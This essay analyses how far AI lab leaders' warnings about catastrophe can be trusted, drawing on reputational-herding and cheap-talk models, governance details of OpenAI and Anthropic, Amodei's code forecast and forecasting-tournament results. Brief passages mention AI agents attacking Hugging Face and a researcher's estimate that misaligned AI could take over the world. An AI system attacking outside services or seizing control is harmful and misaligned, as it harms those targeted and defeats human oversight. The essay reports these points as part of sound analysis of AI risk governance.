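According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the company that runs the business, and can replace them at any time. Other shareholders have less power. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group critical of OpenAI, reports from OpenAI's corporate filings that a two-thirds vote can remove directors, but that the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the vote requires two thirds of all shares, and the Foundation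 voted the 26 per cent it held in October 2025 against a removal, about 90 per cent of the remaining shares would have to be in favour.

The Foundation's power is less independent than it looks. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that Zico Kolter was the only director on the Foundation's board who didn't also sit on the company's. OpenAI had promised to have at least two such directors within a year of its October 2025 restructuring, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its own board, and the chief executives of the banks Nubank and BNY to both boards. Christiano can presumably assess a forecast about catastrophe better than most directors can. Both banks are OpenAI customers, which gives their chief executives other reasons to care what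 Altman says.

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes two unusual shares in the company's structure. One gives the seven founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and each continuing founder has an equal say in how to use them. The other lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees, elect and remove a majority of the directors, so the trust could install a board that would dismiss Amodei. But Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who read the prospectus closely, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

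Public investors have little say at either company, and even less at Meta and xAI. Zuckerberg and Musk both control their companies through shares with extra votes, so neither faces the abrupt penalty that Zwiebel's model requires. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces parts of Anthropic's arrangement to theirs. Hassabis is most like the managers in the models, since his superiors can replace him without asking shareholders, but they have many reasons to keep or replace him that are unrelated to how well he judges catastrophe risk.

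### Altman's dismissal in November 2023

Only one of these leaders has lost his job. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

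Nobody has claimed that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for a bad forecast. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and found that it didn't arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for the dismissal, was more critical of Altman in 2024, saying that he had withheld information from the board and misinformed it about the company's safety processes. The accounts differ on how much safety mattered, but in both the issue was whether the directors could believe what Altman told them. Neither gives his public warnings about catastrophic risk, which he had been making for years, as a reason for the dismissal.

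Shortly before the dismissal, Altman objected to an academic paper Toner had co-authored, which compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She left the board when he returned, but she had also voted to dismiss him, so her departure is poor evidence of a penalty for the paper. His objection concerned loyalty to the company rather than a mistaken statement, because nothing had happened that could have proved her wrong.

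The episode therefore confirms that a lab leader can lose his job overnight, but doesn't show that he could lose it over a mistaken or isolated forecast. It also shows that the directors mattered less as evaluators than employees and Microsoft, who reversed the decision. Both had a stake in the outcome apart from their opinion of Altman's judgement. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the deal was at risk if he didn't return.

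### One position, several audiences

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how differently these audiences can react. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report based on one by Politico, describes how Anthropic refused to let the military use its tools for certain offensive operations. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. But Anthropic's Claude app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart, and hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting the company's position.

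That dispute was about how the military could use AI, but Anthropic expects similar trouble over its statements about risk. Newsbeast reports that the company told investors its public positions on safety and regulation could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing and unfavourable visa decisions for its staff. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company also says that failing to take a position could bring a backlash.

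Investors seem to tolerate alarming statements. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* cites Anthropic's warning that AI could kill up to 8 billion people, and puts the company's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion. Investors can't vote Amodei out, but he still needs their money. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in Anthropic's filing. But Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down the danger for investors. In his reading, the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and understates how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety.

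Some employees instead penalise leaders for sounding too relaxed, and a leader who does so can lose the researchers who know most about the danger. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month.

When a leader has several audiences, there may be no conventional statement that protects him from blame. Suppose a warning would raise his standing with recruits by 10 points and lower it with officials by 20. He gains from giving it only if he cares more than twice as much about his standing with recruits as with officials. Two leaders with the same evidence could then say different things because one has more trouble hiring and the other depends more on government contracts. If they needed the same people, they could say the same thing even with different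 evidence.

### Money, lawsuits and shared reputations

Models in which leaders risk only their reputations leave out their own money. In another article on the offering, Financial Express reports that Amodei will hold about 237 million shares after selling some, or 3.2 per cent of the class that investors can buy. Near the expected valuation, those shares would be worth tens of billions of dollars, so a statement that lowered the share price by 1 per cent would cost him hundreds of millions on paper.

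In Scharfstein and Stein's model, a stake in the return made the second manager more honest. But a share price also depends on what investors believe today, so a leader with a large shareholding can gain by persuading them.

Bonini, Pavesi and Scotti (2011), in *Financial Analysts and Collective Reputation*, combine the two motives. Their expert wants listeners to think well of experts, and also wants them to believe that the state is high. His payoff is

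k × (listeners' probability that the state is high) + (1 − k) × (reputation),

where k, between 0 and 1, is the weight he gives to persuasion. With the baseline numbers used before, half of the experts are able, and listeners start at even odds. An expert whose evidence says "low" can raise their probability from 35 to 65 per cent by saying "high". He is more likely to be wrong if he does, and will lose reputation if so. He reports "low" honestly only if k is below about 0.25.

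Bonini and colleagues treat reputation as shared by all experts, and they find that a better reputation can make experts less honest. In the example, the limit on k is 0.16 when a fifth of experts are able, 0.25 when half are, and 0.20 when four fifths are. If nearly everyone already thinks experts are able, a correct report can't improve their reputation much, while an exaggerated one is more persuasive.

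Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation. If the public judges laboratories as a group, a leader can lose standing because of somebody else's error, which is close to the reverse of sharing the blame.

The law also gives leaders reasons both to warn of dangers and to keep quiet about them. Investors may sue a company that leaves a known danger out of its prospectus, so it has a reason to include even remote ones. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that the filing also lists Amodei's reputation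 as a risk. The catastrophe warning would be prudent whether or not Anthropic's leaders believed it, and whether or not any rival had written a similar one. In an interview, however, a leader has a legal reason for caution, because someone harmed by a model could later quote his warning as proof that he had known about the danger.

### When listeners doubt the speaker's motives

Besides wondering whether the speaker is good at judging risk, evaluators may wonder whether he is telling them what he thinks. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives they don't know. An untrustworthy person can gain by giving accurate and useful information for a while and then exploiting the trust he has earned, so a record of honest statements about small matters is limited evidence of honesty when billions of dollars are at stake.

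Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers how such suspicion affects an honest adviser. His example is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, her listeners will think it more likely that she is racist and will take her later advice less seriously. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks wrong.

The model works in the same way for a lab leader who advises officials on whether AI needs strict rules. Suppose strict rules are equally likely to be right or wrong, and the leader's evidence is correct 75 per cent of the time. He is equally likely to be honest, wanting what the officials want, or biased, wanting strict rules in any case because they would burden his rivals. The biased leader cares equally about the present decision and a later one. (The accuracy is from Morris's own examples, and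 the remaining figures follow from his formulas.)

1. If an honest leader tells the truth, he warns only when his evidence is alarming. A biased one always warns.
2. Officials discount warnings accordingly. After one, they think strict rules are right with a probability of 58 per cent, where a leader they trusted completely would have moved them to 75. A reassurance moves them down to 25 per cent, because only an honest leader would offer one.
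3. A warning lowers the leader's reputation for honesty from 0.50 to 0.43 if strict rules turn out to have been right, and to 0.20 if they don't. A reassurance raises it to 1 in either case.
4. An honest leader with alarming evidence must therefore choose between improving the present decision and keeping his influence over the later one.
5. With these numbers, he warns unless the later decision matters to him more than about twelve times as much as the present one. Beyond that point he can't be expected always to tell the truth. If the later decision matters enough, officials learn nothing from what either type says.

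The updating rule for a warning that proves right is

λγ / (λγ + (1 − λ)[γ + (1 − γ)ν]),

where λ is the leader's starting reputation for honesty, γ is the accuracy of his evidence, and ν is the probability that a biased leader warns despite reassuring evidence. Here ν is 1. Whenever it is above 0, the result is smaller than λ, so an honest leader loses reputation by giving a correct warning.

The more an honest leader cares about his reputation, the more often he reassures. Warnings then seem even more likely to come from a biased leader, who gains less by giving them. Eventually neither leader's statements are informative, so the honest leader fails to distinguish himself from the biased one.

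In the example, the warning lowers the leader's reputation to 0.33 as soon as he gives it, before anyone knows whether strict rules were right. This penalty applies even if other leaders give the same warning. Five leaders under the same suspicion could therefore all avoid warnings without copying anyone or sharing blame.

### Are the warnings marketing, or a bid for favourable rules?

Critics have accused lab leaders of using warnings about AI to win favourable rules and to market their products. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in October 2023 of lobbying for *regulatory capture*, meaning getting governments to write rules that favour one's own company. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Critics who see the warnings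 as marketing argue that a leader who calls his product dangerous is also telling investors and customers how powerful it is.

Hassabis rejected LeCun's claim and argued that work on such risks has to begin well before they become urgent. Altman, who was also accused, had told a Senate committee in May 2023 that new rules should fall on the largest companies, including his own, and spare small ones. Amodei answered Sacks's charge by saying that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. He also pointed out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, spares companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

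These replies are a fairly good answer to the accusation that the leaders want to crush start-ups, but they don't address the possibility that a very large company can meet a rule more cheaply than a mid-sized competitor can. Companies' actions on particular bills are better evidence than their general calls for regulation. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, in 2024. That counts against the idea that it wants any strict rule it can get, though a company that wanted only rules that favoured it might also have opposed the bill.

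In Morris's model, concern for his reputation would keep an adviser honest if he could prove afterwards what evidence he had seen. This suggests that a sincere leader could reduce suspicion more by publishing test results that outsiders can repeat than by giving another interview. Actions that require a sacrifice can also separate honest people from biased ones when words can't. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. A delay costs money, so it is harder to dismiss as marketing. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is less clear evidence of sincerity, because it lost the company government business but won it customers.

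Morris assumes that everyone knows which way a biased adviser leans, which is doubtful for AI. LeCun and Sacks suspect people who sound alarmed, while others suspect that a leader who sounds calm is protecting his sales. Morris expects messages to cluster in the middle when an adviser might be biased in either direction and there are more than two possible messages. For lab leaders, the middle might be that AI could be catastrophic but that careful companies can manage the danger. Honest people with moderate evidence would say the same, so the wording alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

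Doubts about motives also make ability harder to judge. *Good Lies* (2019), which models an adviser whom listeners judge on both integrity and ability, points out that untruthful advice reveals little about the quality of the adviser's information. If a leader predicts a disaster by 2028 and none occurs, people who thought he was exaggerating will conclude that he never believed the prediction, rather than that he is a poor judge of risk.

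One way to tell whether listeners doubt a speaker's ability or motives is to compare how they react to the same warning from speakers with different interests. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. Leaving changed his interests but not his ability or his evidence at the time. If listeners believed him more afterwards, they had been discounting his warnings because of his motives, which an ability model would not include. A motive model better fits the politicians and rivals who accuse lab leaders of fear-mongering, since they object to the warnings without waiting for an outcome. An ability model would fit a board or parent company that had kept a leader's private forecasts, compared them with what happened, and been more lenient about errors that the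 leader's peers had also made.

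## Checking what happens when the forecast is never scored

The sharing-the-blame models assume that evaluators later score a forecast by checking it against the facts. A warning of catastrophe may never be checked, and many warnings have no deadline.

The two-manager example shows what happens without that assumption. A and B are now lab leaders, and each either raises an alarm about a coming catastrophe or gives reassurance that none is coming. The other numbers are as before, including the unrealistic even odds, which some calculations below relax. The calculations are again illustrative.

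### When nobody learns the outcome

If the evaluator never finds out whether the danger was real, he can only compare B's statement with A's. Suppose he expects both A and B to be honest. With correlated signals, B's reputation is 0.60 if he agrees with A and 0.33 if he dissents, the same averages as in the original example. With independent signals, it is 0.54 if he agrees and 0.45 if he dissents.

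The table shows what B can expect when his own evidence contradicts A's statement.

| Signals | Outcome becomes known: copy A | Outcome becomes known: dissent | Outcome stays unknown: copy A | Outcome stays unknown: dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Independent | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

A leader gains more from copying when the outcome stays unknown. With independent signals, B has an incentive to copy only because the outcome is missing, and would otherwise be indifferent. Two honest leaders with independent signals who agree are right about 78 per cent of the time, whereas a leader who copies against his own evidence is right only half the time. A known outcome would expose some of these false agreements.

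Honest reporting can't last under these conditions. B's reward now depends only on whether he agrees with A, so if agreeing helps him, it does so whatever his evidence was. The evaluator works this out, ignores B's statement and leaves B's reputation at 0.50. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove more generally that an expert can't convey anything if the evaluator learns about the state only from the expert and opinion leans one way at the start. They contrast this with a 1996 model by Adam Brandenburger and Ben Polak, in which speakers who sometimes randomise can still convey a little.

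At even odds, A has no reason to lie, because the evaluator can't judge his ability from his statement alone. That changes if the evaluator already thinks one outcome is more likely. If the evaluator thinks a catastrophe is 10 per cent likely, a smart leader would have alarming evidence 26 per cent of the time and a dumb one 50 per cent of the time. An evaluator who expected honesty would lower an alarmed leader's reputation to 0.34 and raise a reassuring one's to 0.60. An evaluator who thought a catastrophe 90 per cent likely would do the reverse. Either way, even the first speaker does best to repeat what the evaluator already believes.

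With no established error, there is no blame to share, only a premium for agreeing, either with a peer or with the evaluator.

Asking the leaders separately still helps if the evaluator starts at even odds. With correlated signals, a leader who doesn't know the other's answer expects 0.50 from honesty and 0.43 from lying, so the other answer partly substitutes for an outcome. But if the evaluator starts at 10 per cent, both leaders will reassure him even if he asks them separately.

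### When a catastrophe would leave nobody to judge

Now suppose evaluators do score the forecasts, but only if no catastrophe occurs. This would happen if a catastrophe killed everyone, or did so much damage that nobody still cared who had predicted it. A leader who cares about his reputation then only has to consider the world in which every alarm was false.

With correlated signals, if A has raised an alarm, B gets 0.53 for a reassurance and 0.46 for repeating the alarm. If A has given a reassurance, B gets 0.65 for repeating it and 0.13 for a lone alarm. With independent signals, B gets 0.62 for a reassurance and 0.29 for an alarm, whatever A said. A faces the same choice, so both give reassurances regardless of their evidence.

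A and B still share some of the blame, since raising an alarm hurts B much less when A has raised one too. But B doesn't join in, because he does even better by contradicting A.

The result is less extreme if people would still judge the leaders after a catastrophe. If the starting odds of a catastrophe are even, a first speaker with alarming evidence thinks one is 65 per cent likely. He will raise the alarm if his reputation after a catastrophe matters to him at least 54 per cent as much as his reputation without one. If he thinks a catastrophe is only 10 per cent likely, his reputation after one has to matter at least nine times as much as his reputation without one.

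This version of the theory therefore predicts shared reassurance, so shared alarm among lab leaders counts against it. That evidence is weaker when the warnings give no date. If a leader says only that AI could end in disaster, a decade without one would not prove him wrong, and he could always credit precautions that his warning encouraged.

### When the forecast is a probability

A leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent still thinks it probably won't happen. Suppose another leader says 2 per cent, and an evaluator starts out thinking that either is equally likely to have the right number. If the deadline passes without a catastrophe, the first leader had given that outcome a probability of 75 per cent and the second 98 per cent. The evaluator's probability that the first leader is right therefore falls from 50 to 43 per cent. A catastrophe would raise it to 93 per cent,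 but there might be no survivors to score the forecasts.

The evaluator would need about eleven independent forecasts, all followed by no catastrophe, to be 95 per cent sure of the second leader. But lab leaders are all forecasting the same catastrophe, and each year without it adds only a little evidence. If both forecasts cover the next 75 years and spread the risk evenly over them, ten years without a catastrophe would leave the evaluator at 49 per cent for the first leader and 51 per cent for the second.

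Because an evaluator can learn so little from the outcome, he will be tempted to compare the leaders with each other or with his own opinion. That restores the reward for agreeing, even though the forecast technically has a deadline.

### Why speakers who want to look accurate shade their reports

A long series of probabilities would help only if speakers reported what they believed. Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory of *reputational cheap talk* explains why speakers might not, even when the outcome is certain to become known. "Cheap talk" means that making a statement carries no direct penalty and the speaker can't prove what evidence she had. Their result that an expert has at most two believable messages comes from this theory.

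In the version that Ottaviani and Sørensen work out in most detail, the expert's evidence s lies between −1 and 1. Its sign shows which way it points and its size shows how strongly. The probability density of getting evidence s is

(1 + s × t × x)/2,

where t is her ability, between 0 and 1, and x is the state. If t is 0, every value of s is equally likely whatever the truth is. The higher t is, the more often her evidence points strongly in the right direction.

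Suppose x is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and half of experts have an ability of 1 and half an ability of 0. An expert who doesn't know her ability and gets evidence of 0.8 should think x = 1 is 70 per cent likely. The table shows the reputation she can expect from an evaluator who assumes she reports honestly.

| What she says | Reputation if x = 1 | Reputation if x = −1 | Average she expects |
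|---|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 60 per cent | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| 50 per cent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

She does best by saying 60 per cent. The milder statement leaves her 0.06 worse off if she is right and 0.21 better off if she is wrong. An evaluator who knows this will read "60 per cent" as 70, but then she has a reason to say something milder still, so no scheme in which each strength of evidence has its own statement is stable.

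Adding a few broad categories doesn't solve the problem. Suppose experts can say "likely", "unlikely" or "can't tell", and are supposed to say "likely" when their evidence is above 0.5. If an expert right at the border says "likely", the evaluator will group her with experts who have much stronger evidence and judge her as if hers were equally strong. She can expect a reputation of 0.47. Saying "can't tell" guarantees her 0.50, so she says that instead. The experts who still say "likely" now have stronger evidence on average, which gives the next expert at the border the same reason to switch, until everybody says "can't tell".

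When experts can make only two statements, they have no safe middle option. The expert says which way her evidence points and gets 0.60 if she is right and 0.33 if she is wrong.

Even two statements can convey information only if the evaluator's initial opinion is fairly balanced. Under this formula, no expert, however able, can convey anything if the evaluator initially puts the probability of catastrophe below one third or above two thirds. For the mix of experts in the example, that probability has to be between about 49 and 51 per cent. The limits depend on the formula, and the two-signal model allowed a much wider range, from 35 to 65 per cent. But in either model, an evaluator who starts at 10 per cent would learn nothing from an expert who cares only about reputation. In both models, an expert who knows her own ability can still convey something.

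Ottaviani and Sørensen find that competition doesn't change what experts say when their signals are independent and each expert's reward depends on her reputation relative to the others in the standard expected-utility way. The result doesn't cover contests in which the expert with the highest reputation takes the whole reward.

If lab leaders behave like these experts, their stated probabilities will bunch around at most two positions and be less accurate than forecasts an outsider could make from the same evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen write that "the forecasters do not say what they think", so scoring the literal numbers would be a mistake. Honest people can also fall into two camps, so bunching alone wouldn't show that anyone is misreporting their beliefs.

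### Amodei's forecast about code

Lab leaders do put dates on some of their forecasts. In March 2025, Amodei said he expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months, and that it might be writing essentially all of it in twelve.

People disagreed about what he had predicted. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took him to mean all code anyone produces. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives him the benefit of the doubt and considers only code at Anthropic.

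Amodei claimed the forecast had come true on the narrower reading. Six months after making it, he said Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. Soon afterwards he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but added that this held on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research estimated, partly from private conversations with Anthropic employees, that Claude was writing about half of the code the company merged into its codebase.

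The share kept rising. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted an Anthropic spokesperson's figure of 70 to 90 per cent for the whole company, while Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, put it at "pretty much 100%". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports more than 80 per cent of merged code for May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* cites the company's prospectus for a September 2026 figure of more than 90 per cent of contributions. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, and that no third party has verified several of the company's internal metrics.

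If these measures are comparable, Anthropic probably passed 90 per cent between 14 and 18 months after the forecast, more than twice Amodei's outer limit. On the broader reading, the forecast was much less accurate. Outside the leading labs, Fortune's figures were about 30 per cent at Microsoft and 29 per cent for the Python functions that American programmers put on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

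Still, Amodei foresaw a change from almost nothing to almost everything, so it would be unfair for people who had expected little change to say "I told you so." The published verdicts vary a lot. After six months, The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast and got an F, based on its own estimates from industry surveys. After a year, the technology blog Daring Fireball expected to laugh at the forecast, but its *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that Amodei was wrong only in oversimplifying. Even a forecast with a date can't be scored unless people agree on whose code counts and how to measure it.

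### What the code forecast reveals about its author

The Redwood Research author had expected the forecast to fail, and estimates that he gained a little over one bit of credit relative to Amodei. One bit means that the result was twice as likely on his view as on Amodei's, so an evaluator who had given them even odds would now give him about 67 per cent and Amodei 33. An evaluator comparing the leaders who said 25 and 2 per cent would learn less than that from 75 years without a catastrophe.

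But the credit is for a different kind of forecast, about how Amodei's own staff would use his own product. He knew more about this than outsiders did, and he could influence it. Redwood Research suggests that employees may have pushed the share up by using Claude as much as possible, to test it and learn how to work with it. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, calculates the figure used to judge whether its chief executive was right, and benefits when that figure is high.

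The post's author considered Amodei too bullish about code but is also very worried about catastrophe. He thinks there is about a 20 per cent chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers didn't intend, takes over the world within ten years. Amodei warns of disaster too, so an evaluator who used the code forecast to choose between alarm and calm would get contradictory results, with the author's success counting for alarm and Amodei's miss counting against it.

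The episode may be better evidence of Amodei's candour than of his judgement. Redwood Research is more troubled that he didn't clearly admit the miss than by the miss itself, because Anthropic wants the public to trust what it reports about risk. That seems right to me as a matter of evidence, because outsiders can now check how a leader describes a failed forecast, but not his judgement of catastrophe.

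More forecasts of this kind would show how well a leader makes near-term predictions, but not how well that skill carries over to judging catastrophe. If the link is as weak as the one assumed earlier between business success and judging catastrophe, even a record long enough to prove that a leader forecasts well in the near term would raise the chance that he is a good judge of catastrophe only from 50 to about 55 per cent, and further successes would not raise it any higher.

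Some near-term claims also become harder to score as AI improves. Anthropic says that if the current trend holds, AI systems could do tasks in 2026 that take a skilled person days, and tasks in 2027 that take weeks. The trend comes from METR's tests. Claude Mythos Preview, which could work for at least 16 hours, was already near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Scoring the 2027 forecast would require tests that include week-long tasks.

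### What an accident would reveal

A serious but non-catastrophic accident seems like a better test, because it concerns danger as well as capability. How much we can learn from it depends on what each leader's view implied about accidents beforehand.

Suppose the leader who says 25 per cent had also given such an accident a 50 per cent chance of happening within two years, and the leader who says 2 per cent had given it a 20 per cent chance. If we started out thinking the two were equally likely to be right, an accident would raise the more worried leader's chance of being right to 71 per cent. Two years without one would lower it to 38 per cent. Either result would change the odds more than 75 years without a catastrophe would.

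A leader who gives only a figure for catastrophe hasn't supplied the numbers for accidents, so the evaluator has to make them up. After an accident, the worried leader can call it a warning, and the calm one can say that people noticed the problem and contained it, as he had expected. Neither would be lying, but both would be adding a forecast that they hadn't made beforehand.

If the accident happens at a leader's own company and he cares about his reputation as a manager, he also has a reason to describe it as minor.

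### Do accurate forecasters agree about catastrophe?

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on the accuracy of forecasts in this field is slow and that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute has made the most direct attempt to test whether near-term accuracy still helps in judging long-run forecasts.

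A 2022 tournament had 169 participants, including experts on particular risks and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, including how likely each was to cause a global disaster. The two groups exchanged arguments for four months. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and that neither group changed the other's views much.

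Thirty-eight of the questions had answers by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' accuracy on those questions with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others.

The study measured participants' beliefs about catastrophe but couldn't measure how accurate those beliefs were. If the forecasters who were accurate on other questions had leaned strongly one way, that would have been some reason to lean with them. They didn't, so the study gives no reason to prefer the views of the worried participants or the calm ones. It also leaves open whether some participants are good at judging catastrophe.

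It could also have missed a modest link. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. If luck accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in scores on the 38 questions, a true correlation of 0.25 would show up as about 0.14. (The 70 per cent is an assumption for illustration.)

The questions about AI seem at first to favour the more worried group. Both groups underestimated progress, but the superforecasters did so by more.

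| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' view as on the other group's, which would raise the probability of the experts' view from 50 to 98 per cent. But they probably aren't independent, because all four depend on how fast language models improved. If we treat them as a single result, to which the experts gave an average probability of 24.6 per cent and the other group 9.7 per cent, the probability of the experts' view rises only from 50 to 72 per cent.

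Even that may give the experts too much credit, because they overestimated progress in climate technology by more than the superforecasters did. For 2024, experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. People who expect every technology to advance quickly will seem perceptive about AI even if they are wrong about carbon capture. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

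Individual participants from both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the number of questions about unlikely events, which did not happen. Applied to catastrophe, the same rule would predict none each year and be right until one happened. Scoring leaders largely on such near-term questions would favour the reassuring ones, for much the same reason that an evaluator who can judge only if the world survives would favour them.

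The next questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and superforecasters 1 per cent. If he has, even odds between the two groups will move to 90 to 10 in favour of the experts. If he hasn't, they will move to 52 to 48 in favour of the superforecasters.

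## Applying the checks to what lab leaders said and disclosed

### The extinction statement and the numbers that followed

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be given the same global priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, along with Hinton and several hundred researchers and public figures. Musk and Zuckerberg did not. In March, Musk had signed a more demanding open letter, which asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months and which Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign.

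The costs in the table are rough judgements.

| Date | Who said or did what | Cost to the speaker | Public news shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Musk signs the letter asking for a pause | Small: he had not yet announced xAI | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 16 May 2023 | Altman asks a Senate committee to license the most powerful models | Some: OpenAI would need a licence too | Hinton leaves Google |
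| 30 May 2023 | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis sign the extinction statement | Almost none | The same three meet Britain's prime minister on 24 May |
| October 2023 | Amodei: 10 to 25 per cent | Some: critics can quote a figure | Britain prepares a summit on AI safety |
| March 2024 | Musk: 10 or 20 per cent | Small | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman and takes him back |
| February 2025 | Musk: 20 per cent | Small | DeepSeek releases a cheap Chinese rival |
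| July 2025 | Hassabis: no figure, but more than zero and probably not negligible | Small | AI companies compete for researchers |
| September 2025 | Amodei: 25 per cent | Some | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| January 2026 | Amodei: danger is closer than in 2023, no figure | Some | Public talk turns to AI's opportunities |
| September 2026 | Musk: more dangerous than nuclear weapons, no figure | Small | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
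| November 2026 | Amodei: the risk depends on what people do | Small | Companies promise outside evaluators |

For the signatures to be reputational herding, at least one signatory must have had reassuring evidence and signed anyway. That is unlikely given the older record, which shows that Altman and Amodei were concerned about AI's risks years before 2023. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his work on AI's risks to 2016. But Altman's 2015 post recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Musk had recommended six months earlier, so an observer weighing Altman's and Musk's views should count Bostrom's argument only once.

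The published list doesn't show the order in which people signed. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis could have learned whether the others intended to sign when they met the prime minister, but nothing shows that they discussed the statement there.

Signing the sentence also required very little of them. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 25 per cent can sign it, but so can someone who puts it at 1 per cent, and comfortably, since 1 per cent of 8 billion people is 80 million expected deaths.

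Zuckerberg and Musk, the two who did not sign the statement, both had simpler reasons than the one Zwiebel's model suggests. Zuckerberg had called talk of AI doomsday irresponsible in 2017, and Musk had already asked for more than the statement did. The model at first seems to fit their absences because nobody can fire either of them.

### Two similar figures for different events

This vague agreement comes with few numbers. Among the lab leaders, only Amodei and Musk have given figures repeatedly, and theirs are close together. Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2023 that there was "some chance" of the worst outcome. Hassabis, on the same podcast in 2025, declined to give a number because it would imply more precision than anyone has.

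In March 2024 Musk said that he probably agreed with Hinton on 10 or 20 per cent. Hinton has said that his own impression is above 50 per cent, but that he gives 10 to 20 to account for people who are less worried. So Musk adopted a figure that was already partly an average of other people's opinions. An outsider who treats Hinton's and Musk's figures as separate estimates, and then adds those of Hinton's less worried colleagues, will count the colleagues' opinions three times.

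This copying looks more like learning than reputational herding. Both men acknowledged that they were using other people's judgement. A person protecting his reputation for ability would have little reason to announce, as Hinton did, that he privately held a different view.

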